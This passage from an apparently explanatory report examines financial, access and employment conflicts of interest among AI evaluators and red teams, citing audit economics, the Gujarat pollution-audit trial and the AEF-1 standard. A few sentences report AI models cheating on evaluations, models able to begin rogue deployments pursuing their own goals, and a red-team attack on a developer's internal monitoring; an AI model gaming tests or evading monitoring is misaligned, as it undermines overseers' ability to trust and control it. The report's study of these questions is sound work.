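The difference is about 1.79 renewals. Each renewal is worth $400,000, so the harsh report costs the firm about $716,000 in expected revenue, more than the fee for writing it. If the client forgives the firm after one year, so only the first renewal is at greater risk, the loss is still about $413,000. The figures are invented, and a firm's profit would be much smaller than its revenue. But if the firm's profit margin is the same every year, the harsh report still costs it more in expected profit than the current contract earns.

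Illinois's audit law bars fees that depend on the result, but a rule like this does not change this sum. It protects the $400,000 the firm is already earning, but not the renewals.

Leniency has a cost too, if somebody finds the weakness that the firm played down and other clients leave. With a 10% chance of exposure, though, the firm would have to lose about $7.2 million each time for honesty to pay better. Clients keep most reports confidential, so the chance may well be lower. The possible safeguards change different parts of the calculation:

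| Term | In the example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals that the client controls | 4 | A five-year contract that the client cannot cancel, or a ban on rehiring the firm, cuts this to 0 |
| Renewal chance after a mild or harsh report | 90% or 60% | The two can become equal if somebody other than the client assigns the work |
| Revenue from each renewal | $400,000 | Splitting the work between two firms halves what each could lose |
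| Chance that leniency comes to light | 10% | A second team repeats part of the test, or the client publishes the report |
| Cost to the firm if it does | Leniency pays below about $7.2 million | The firm can lose its accreditation, or its pay depends on its accuracy |

These safeguards have gaps. A firm that cannot return to a client after a five-year contract may still want a reputation for leniency to attract the next one. A cap on the share of its income a firm may earn from one client would not reduce the $716,000 loss, but would make it easier to bear. A $400,000 contract is 40% of the income of a firm that earns $1 million a year, but only 2% for one that earns $20 million.

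Some evidence suggests that the amount of business at stake matters. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research that compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

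### Access in place of a fee

A non-profit that refuses payment can face a similar calculation about access instead of money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models. Its founder, Barnes, listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR could buy the tokens instead, at some expense, but it could not buy access to a developer's offices or unreleased models.

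In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over a test's design from control over the money, computing power and model access it needs. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint exercises. They found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources were at most partly independent. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat and continue the work. But the distinction is useful when a company announces that evaluators "set their own priorities", because the company may still decide which models they can test and for how long.

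They also draw on an argument that researchers who rely on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk, even if nobody censors them. This pressure might affect the wording of a red-team report more than its numbers. A tester might describe a flaw as "worth monitoring" when an outsider would call it serious, or choose a less sensitive topic for the next visit.

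The dependence is partly mutual. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a field of a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. An evaluator that offends one leading developer loses much of its subject matter. But a developer that drops a well-known evaluator has few replacements and will face awkward questions, particularly now that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised access.

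### Staff who move between tester and developer

A tester who used to work for a developer knows where its engineers cut corners and which documents to ask for, but may also have friends there, own its shares, or hope to return. AI companies pay much more than most non-profits can, and Barnes wrote that METR competes with them directly for staff. A tester considering a job at the company may not want to embarrass the people who would interview them.

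Friendships and shared training can also narrow what both sides look for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* quotes other researchers' description of "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often have similar ideas about AI's dangers. If both groups think mainly about biological weapons and loss of control, neither may think to check whether a chatbot gives worse advice to customers who write in Romanised Thai. This oversight would come from shared assumptions rather than leniency, so a declaration of financial interests would not reveal it.

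According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to hire former employees, but a weaker reason to let them judge their former colleagues' work without disclosing the connection.

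### Investors and donors with stakes in AI

Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training runs. Anthropic could gain if Goodfire found something damaging about OpenAI, and OpenAI could dismiss an unwelcome finding as a rival's work. If Goodfire evaluated Anthropic, readers would suspect it of leniency. The investment matters less in Goodfire's current role than it would if Goodfire were an outside evaluator.

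Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity in the company they evaluate would not cover such a case, because here the developer holds equity in the tester. A client writing its own conflict rules should prohibit both arrangements, as Illinois does for auditors.

Donations can also put pressure on a tester's independence. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and tests models, publishes the amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can judge how much it depends on one donor. METR names many of its donors on its website but does not give amounts beside the names. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. That money should make it easier for METR to refuse bad terms from a developer, but it also gives METR a reason to keep its largest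 donors happy.

A donor's interests may not be obvious. A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose money if an evaluator reports a serious danger. Someone who gives because they worry about AI may find an alarming report more rewarding than a reassuring one, and the same person can be in both positions.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes wrote that it was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and these donations made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a different position on payment, arguing that evaluators should be paid fairly, as part of a field modelled on larger, established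 industries. Fees would make evaluators less dependent on a few donors, but would introduce the renewal problem.

### Testers with something else to sell

A tester that also sells filters or monitoring may earn more if the system it tests does badly, as Vulcan might have with KBTG's chatbot. Suppose the firm in the renewal example also sells a filter for $150,000 a year, and an alarming report raises the chance of a sale from 10% to 40%. An alarming report then adds $45,000 to the firm's expected first-year revenue.

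This is much less than the $716,000, but the two pressures do not simply cancel out. The firm can overstate the failures that its filter would stop and understate those that need an expensive redesign. The report's overall tone would then be acceptable, but its priorities would be wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law of 2002, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and the paper on verification organisations proposes keeping evaluators out of repair and advisory work for the same reason. A small deployer might find this separation inconvenient, because the firm that found a flaw often knows best how to fix it. The deployer could still ask a different firm to confirm the most expensive recommendations.

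A tester may also earn money by helping customers adopt the developer's product. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, nine months before it named the firm as an evaluator. It also announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found a flaw that made Claude unsuitable for banks, they could damage their colleagues' sales. That conflict remains even if the two companies' planned spending on evaluation pays for a lot of careful testing.

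### When the tester changes hands

Another company may buy an independent tester after a client has chosen it. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a start-up whose software automatically attacks AI applications and grades the results. OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents that do office work. The purchase was still subject to the usual closing conditions.

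Promptfoo had 23 employees. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, as had teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US companies. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gave its reported valuation as $86 million after a July 2025 funding round, though OpenAI did not disclose the purchase price. A large developer can evidently buy a widely used testing tool for a small part of what it spends on computing.

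Suppose a bank uses Promptfoo to choose between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. OpenAI would now own the tool used to compare them. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the software open source and to keep supporting many providers' models. The open code is a safeguard because the bank can read the attacks and grading rules and check that they treat both models alike. But the bank cannot see which attacks the team decided not to write, or whether the team gave low priority to a weakness common in OpenAI's models.

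Bringing the tests into Frontier may also lead companies that would never have hired a red team to run basic attacks, because the tool is already there. But a bank that builds an agent on OpenAI's platform, with OpenAI's model, and tests it with OpenAI's tool has not had an outside test, even if the bank's own staff ran it.

If a security vendor bought the tester, the pressure would be closer to Vulcan's. The new owner would want the tests to reveal problems that its products solve, and might cut back on tests that don't lead to sales. A contract can require the tester to tell its clients about a change of ownership and let them end the contract without a penalty.

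### Who runs and funds the published tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for such ties across the field. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or slightly more than two per system card.

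The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer had funded an evaluator that helped test its models. The rest of the evaluators' funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if it had been distributed at random.

Chance is a fairly weak comparison, however. Few donors are interested in testing AI models and few organisations do it, so one would expect the same donors and organisations to recur. The concentration matters more when evaluators agree with each other. If two evaluators declare a model safe and both hope for a grant from the same foundation next year, their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they relied on different funders.

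The mapping covers only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some of the most important ones. Developers write the system cards and decide which outside tests to cite in them. Most paid red teaming for deployers, such as the work for KBTG, never appears in a system card. Counting tests also gives a ten-minute benchmark the same weight as six weeks of expert attacks. The mapping shows that outside testing is a minority of the testing developers cite and that its funding comes from few sources, but it does not show that a funder changed a result.

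### A randomised trial with polluting factories

The best evidence that payment can change results comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The rules already included safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

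Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the others under the old rules. For the first group, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, which was probably less than it cost to take the measurements.
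3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard, and many of these were just below the limit. The new rules cut false passes by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

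The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have helped much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could simply have kept the extra money. The trial lasted only two years, and in a longer trial the people who repeated the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors.

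### How far the comparison carries over

Illinois's audits will probably be the closest match from 2028, because large developers will have to commission and pay for them. Gujarat's experience suggests that formal rules are not enough if the client chooses the auditor. Certification and a limit on repeat business, both common proposals for AI auditors, were already in force there when 29% of the readings were false passes.

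That percentage is not an estimate for AI. Gujarat's auditors apparently often sold reports without taking all the measurements. Well-known AI evaluators publish much of their work under their own names, so they have more to lose from a false report than those auditors did. Many of their staff also chose the job because they worry about AI, which probably makes them less willing to write one.

Pollution is also easier to check than a model's weaknesses. A second team can sample the same chimney two weeks later and compare both readings with the legal limit. A second red team might find different weaknesses because it is more skilled, because the developer has changed the model, or by luck. A lenient red team is also more likely to skip an attack than to report a false number. A repeat test can reveal the omission but cannot easily prove that the first team was at fault.

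Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. More truthful reports reduced pollution because the worst plants had reason to fear the consequences. Most companies that commission a red team face no such regulator, and they can avoid an unwelcome tester by not testing at all. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year in Gujarat. With only a handful of specialised AI evaluators, random assignment would still give a developer a good chance of getting the one it wanted.

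Clients can therefore learn more from the trial about the direction of the pressure than about its size. Gujarat's low audit prices were a warning that anyone could have noticed. A bank can check for the same warning by comparing a firm's quote with the expert hours and number of attempts in the test plan, and asking how the firm can do the work for that price.

### The criticism of non-profit evaluators

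Refusing fees has not protected non-profit evaluators from criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter demanded that embedded evaluators be independent. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic adviser that funds work on AI.

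Many of the charities have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing disasters caused by AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the investors owned oil companies, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator "Cleaner Futures". He then applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the full details.

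That is a fair test, and some reasonable people would probably answer yes. The argument does not depend on anyone behaving badly, because the public needs to be able to trust the evaluators as well as get accurate reports from them. But on a map of connections, a small grant from years ago looks much like one that pays most of an organisation's salaries, and the map cannot show which way a donor's influence would push. Bak-Coleman also acknowledges exceptions among the twelve.

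Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading AI companies, Curi reported in September 2026, and others have attacked METR staff for links to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no money from leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The timing answers part of the objection, but it might also help to know when discussions about the board seat began.

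The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would have direct competitors judging each other. Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for paying clients and so depend on those clients to renew their contracts. The White House preferred to let the industry police itself, which is less independent than any of these.

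*Clarifying METR's auditing role* answered some of this criticism earlier, saying that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The correction was useful, but it is harder to rely on now that METR has a team in Anthropic's offices and developers point to outside evaluators as a check on their work.

### Unwelcome results from dependent testers

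Evaluators that depend on developers for access have still published findings that those developers probably did not welcome. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to begin "minimal rogue deployments", in which they pursue goals of their own. In October 2026 METR described a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed a warning threshold.

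METR does not seem to have lost access because of any of this. Anthropic gave it a larger role in October, seven months after METR had published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and OpenAI announced further work with METR in November. In terms of the renewal example, a harsh report may not have much reduced the chance of another invitation. But both companies were under heavy public pressure to admit evaluators at the time, and they might be less patient once public attention moves elsewhere.

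Reassuring results are the better evidence that evaluators do not exaggerate danger to please worried donors. Findings that embarrass developers do not rebut that suspicion. METR roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 after discounting successes that came from cheating, and it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low at the time. An organisation that wanted only to alarm people would have had little reason to publish either conclusion.

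All these examples come from published reports. Outsiders could not detect a conclusion that a tester softened before writing the first draft, or any softening in a report that a paying client kept private. METR is unusually well known and well funded, so its record is weak evidence about a small firm that earns 40% of its income from one bank. Researchers could learn more by comparing reports on the same model from testers with different ties, as the credit-rating study did, if enough companies would let them see unpublished reports.

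## Checking and strengthening independence

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a tester has softened a conclusion, but they can look for the ties that make this likely. A buyer can check for these ties before signing a contract, while a reader of the finished report has to rely on what it discloses.

### Before hiring a tester

When a bank hires a firm to test its chatbot, its risk or internal audit department should choose the firm, receive the report first and decide whether to renew the contract. The team that built the chatbot wants to launch it and may prefer a mild report, while the risk or audit department has less to lose from a harsh one.

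That department should ask questions with checkable answers. "Do you have any conflicts of interest?" is easy to answer with a no. The bank will learn more by asking for:

- the name of everyone who will test the chatbot or review the report, with their employers over the past four years and any shares they hold in AI companies
- the share of the firm's income that comes from the bank, from the model's developer and from that developer's competitors
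- the firm's owners, and every other product or service it sells
- a former client who received bad news from the firm and is willing to talk about it.

The firm should also have to update its answers during the test, since a tester might receive a job offer in the third week.

The contract can limit the client's influence. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes rules for assessing systems with clinical scenarios, and these rules would also suit a red team. The fee does not depend on a favourable result, and the assessors fix the scenarios and scoring criteria before they see the system's answers. The applicant may correct factual errors but has no control over ratings or conclusions.

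The risk department can check a firm's work by planting five known weaknesses in a test copy of the chatbot, without telling the firm or the team that built it. If the firm would normally find each weakness 80% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of reporting one or none. Reporting so few would suggest that the firm was careless or lenient, though the bank could not tell which.

### Reading a finished report

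A red-teaming report should state who chose and paid the testers, what access they had, and what the company could remove. METR opens its recent reports on Anthropic with a statement about redactions and how important they are to its conclusions. A report without such a statement may be honest, but readers cannot tell whether the company edited it heavily.

Testers may also change a draft voluntarily after the company comments on it. In their October review of part of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues said they had made only minor changes in response to feedback and had not altered any conclusions. Few paid firms publish such a statement, but a client's board can ask to compare the first and final drafts.

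METR asks whether a reasonable outsider would lose some trust if they knew the full details. This test can cover ties that no checklist mentions, but METR applies it to itself, and reasonable people may disagree about the answer. Readers can learn more by applying the test to one finding at a time. If a tester hopes to work for a developer, readers have more reason to doubt the tester's praise of that developer's safeguards than a report that they failed.

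### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in for each report. The forum's open letter lists work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early examples of the standard's use.

Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR says that it contributed to AEF-1. Evaluators therefore helped to write the standard that readers use to judge them. Other professions have also helped to write their own standards, and few people know the practical problems better than evaluators do. But readers might expect the standard to be most lenient about the ties that evaluators would find hard to give up.

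Section 2.2 requires that the system provider (the company whose system is under test) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An evaluator that OpenAI owned could not meet this condition when testing OpenAI's models. It is less clear whether an evaluator that earned 40% of its income from OpenAI could meet it, because a large customer can have a lot of influence without formal control.

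Section 2.3 also requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and section 2.4 requires them to clearly disclose any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The standard adds specific questions, including whether a competitor of the system provider holds equity in the evaluator and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

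An evaluator must comply with section 2.2 to meet AEF-1, but it can satisfy section 2.4 despite having many serious conflicts, as long as it discloses them. An evaluator that complies with AEF-1 may therefore still have serious conflicts, and readers have to judge the disclosures themselves.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites AEF-1 as one example of how to turn its conditions on editorial control, access and openness into a standard, but says far more work is needed.

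### Two evaluators' own policies

Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to meet section 2.3. The policy allows Transluce to take money from AI developers and their employees but requires it to publish the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and has carried out no paid evaluations.

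Transluce refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control or rule out a line of research, and it owns no equity in developers. It bars people from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, whether directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. With each set of findings, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. Its OpenAI report should therefore disclose that Anthropic's staff have donated much more to Transluce than OpenAI's staff have.

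However, the policy has a gap because it counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. A donation from someone who had left Anthropic the day before with a large shareholding would not appear in the 32%.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. It bans donations from frontier developers' employees, which removes a source of pressure that Transluce's rule only makes public. But without such donations, Transluce would have had to replace 38% of its revenue, perhaps from a few foundations with interests of their own.

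### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's members in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard is full of loopholes that medical and scientific journals closed long ago.

The clearest gap concerns past and future employment. The checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the system provider or a competitor, so someone who left one of these companies last month, or has an offer to join one next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS treats an interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman found that one contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it assessed, and that the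 report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this.

Bak-Coleman is right about the wording, and the forum could fix it by adding a few words. For now, the general duty in section 2.4 probably covers a recent job or a pending offer, because either is a potential conflict "relevant to the evaluation". An evaluator could still overlook that duty after ticking "no" to the specific question.

Section 2.2 forbids control by the system provider but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. In theory, Anthropic could control a firm that evaluates OpenAI, and AEF-1 would require the firm only to disclose Anthropic's stake. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

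Bak-Coleman's real example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, which will work inside OpenAI. He acknowledges that nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A small stake usually brings little power. A sensible rule would ban control by a competitor, require disclosure of smaller stakes and keep anyone the competitor appointed away from the findings.

Bak-Coleman uses an example of two siblings to illustrate the checklist's gap on family ties. A brother gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation to evaluate it. Their father invests in the company and funds the evaluator through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

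The example is deliberately absurd, but each tie could occur in such a small field. Asking about siblings, close friends and former colleagues would reveal more, but it would intrude somewhat on their privacy. The evaluator could collect these details confidentially and publish only the type of tie and how it responded.

He also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could require anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its income to declare any large holdings in AI developers, and return the money if they refuse, though this rule would probably drive some donors away.

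AEF-1 also cannot remove an evaluator's hope that the company will invite it back. Disclosing this hope would tell readers little, because almost every evaluator has it. Only a change in who decides on future access would help.

Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for running to 19 pages when the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes roughly one, but most of his proposed fixes would make AEF-1 longer. A shorter standard could require disclosure of every relationship in the past four years that a reasonable reader might consider relevant. The forum could then keep its checklist as a reminder, and answering "no" to every question would no longer suggest that there were no conflicts of interest.

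### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how these rules work in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, such as figures on computing power and staffing. It took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

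METR also disclosed that one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. On the AEF-1 checklist, METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, so anyone who read only the checklist would have missed the conflict. Bak-Coleman uses this as evidence against the standard, and it is good evidence, but it also shows that METR disclosed more than the question required.

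The talks could matter a lot in such a small team. If the evaluator worked on the assessment full-time, they did about 40% of the work. A reader would want to know when the talks began, which parts the evaluator wrote and whether someone without such a tie checked those parts. METR could have avoided the problem by taking the evaluator off the project when the talks started, though it might have lost knowledge that was hard to replace.

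It is unclear which way an evaluator hoping for a job at Anthropic would push the result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. A high figure could worry regulators, but it could also please investors, and Bak-Coleman describes the assessment as coming before Anthropic's stock-market listing. A reader told only that the evaluator was "biased towards Anthropic" would therefore not know whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

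A reasonable outsider would probably trust the assessment somewhat less after learning about the job talks. Anthropic's redactions are a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot check whether the talks affected how METR interpreted the missing evidence.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for its role. The article quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees and that it worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' rules.

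METR's record counts against the idea that these ties decide its conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with problems such as its sample size and how its questions were framed. Three months later, METR's staff began the new assessment at Anthropic. But SE Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and better conflict-of-interest rules would not change that.

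### Changing who chooses and who pays

Disclosure reveals a pressure but does not remove it. The remedies below go further, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the tester | The client shops around; the tester fears losing the next contract | The company may still control access | The assigned tester may know less about the system |
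| Pooled funding | The tester depends on one client's fees | Large contributors may influence the fund | Companies must agree to pay, or a law must make them |
| Accreditation | Clients hire unqualified testers or miss their conflicts | Clients can choose the most lenient accredited firm | Fees and paperwork that small firms may struggle to afford |
| A cooling-off period | Testers hope for a job with the company | Friendships and shared assumptions | Recruitment becomes harder |
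| A ban on selling other services | The tester profits from alarming or pleasing the client | The tester still wants to be rehired | The tester loses income, and the client loses convenient advice |
| Several testers at once | One tester hides or misses a problem | The testers may share funders and assumptions | Higher fees and more outsiders with sensitive access |
| Government testing | The tester depends on fees and donations | Political pressure, and often voluntary access | Public money and scarce experts |

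**Assignment.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Random assignment was one of the reforms that together worked in Gujarat. In the renewal example, it would leave the tester with no reason to please the client, as long as the clearinghouse ignored the client's complaints about tone.

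Because the scheme is optional, developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. Customers could counter this by refusing to rely on audits done outside it, or lawmakers could make it compulsory. Because there are so few specialist evaluators, the clearinghouse would also sometimes have to choose between an expert with ties to the developer and an outsider who would need weeks to understand the system.

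The federation also says two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made it harder for federal agencies to act independently and use their expertise. It therefore wants private auditors to do the testing while the government oversees them. But the clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure. An administration that could influence the assignments could give a favoured company a lenient auditor. Choosing auditors at random from a published list, and recording the reason for each exclusion, would make this harder.

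**Pooled funding.** *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies create a fund that would both select and pay assessors. The plan is modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. The first of these grew out of an association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to act before a disaster. Their fund would separate testers from clients more strictly than the TÜV model does, because German car owners usually choose and pay their own inspectors.

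They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. The upper figure would pay for 125 contracts of the size in the renewal example. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on evaluation. If the fund stayed at the proposed size, most of the money for evaluation could still go to evaluators that the developers choose themselves.

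Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, bring the founding members together and provide the first money, and that an independent non-profit then run the fund. They also call for assessors to be rotated, accredited and given a protected way to report interference. The fund's independence would depend heavily on who appoints its board, because if the developers did, they would be collectively choosing their own testers.

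**Accreditation.** The EU's AI Office is developing a way to score outside evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report in October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report may still change. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The AI Office chose the organisations partly for their experience evaluating models, so it may later score some of those that commented on its criteria.

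Evaluators should have to meet separate minimum scores for skill and independence, because a single combined score could let highly skilled testers qualify despite owning shares in the developer. The AI Office also has to avoid setting the minimums too high. If only three organisations in Europe qualified, and all were busy, more developers could use the code of practice's exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Strict independence rules would then lead to less outside testing.

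Somebody also has to check the auditors, an issue Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO* about the White House's agreement with AI companies. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if more companies had to buy it. An accreditation body has a similar conflict if it depends on fees from the firms it accredits, because it loses income whenever it expels one.

**Cooling-off periods.** A cooling-off rule restricts the jobs testers can take next, whereas a look-back rule covers the jobs they used to have. If a tester earns $200,000 and a developer offers $800,000, a one-year ban would cost the tester $600,000, and a tester who knew about the ban beforehand might never join the evaluator. The evaluator could ban moves only to companies the tester had recently assessed, or pay part of the difference. Otherwise, the rule might leave evaluators with mainly applicants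 whom developers do not want.

**A ban on other services** would remove testers' incentive to find problems that their own products solve, but it would also take away income that makes them less dependent on developers. Apollo Research, for example, advertises a monitoring tool, Watcher, and will soon examine how well OpenAI can detect subversion by OpenAI's models. If Apollo had to stop selling Watcher, it might need more money from the companies it evaluates. A narrower rule could forbid Apollo to sell Watcher to a company whose monitoring it had assessed in the past two years.

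**Several testers.** If two independent testers each have a 30% chance of playing down a serious weakness, both will do so only 9% of the time. If they respond in the same way to the same donor, the figure could stay at 30%. A client that pays for a second opinion should therefore choose a team with different funders and, ideally, a different background. The bank, for example, could pair a cybersecurity firm with a consumer group whose testers write like the bank's customers.

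A government testing institute does not need fees or donations, but its government may want the country's own AI companies to succeed. Staff who expect to work in the industry later also have a reason to favour it. Legal powers such as those of the European Commission help testers get access to models, and requiring the institute to publish its results would make it harder for ministers to hide embarrassing ones.

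None of these remedies helps if the test covers the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so it is criticising poorly designed outside assessment, not the idea itself.

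Readers also need to know how thorough an assessment was. In January 2026, researchers who called for regular audits of leading developers proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would probably be nearer the lowest level. Higher levels could conflict with independence, because auditors who stay for years make friends with the developer's staff. Replacing the auditors regularly would reduce this problem but lose what they have learned. A company could replace a third of the team each year to keep some independence and some of that knowledge.

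### Checking an invented firm

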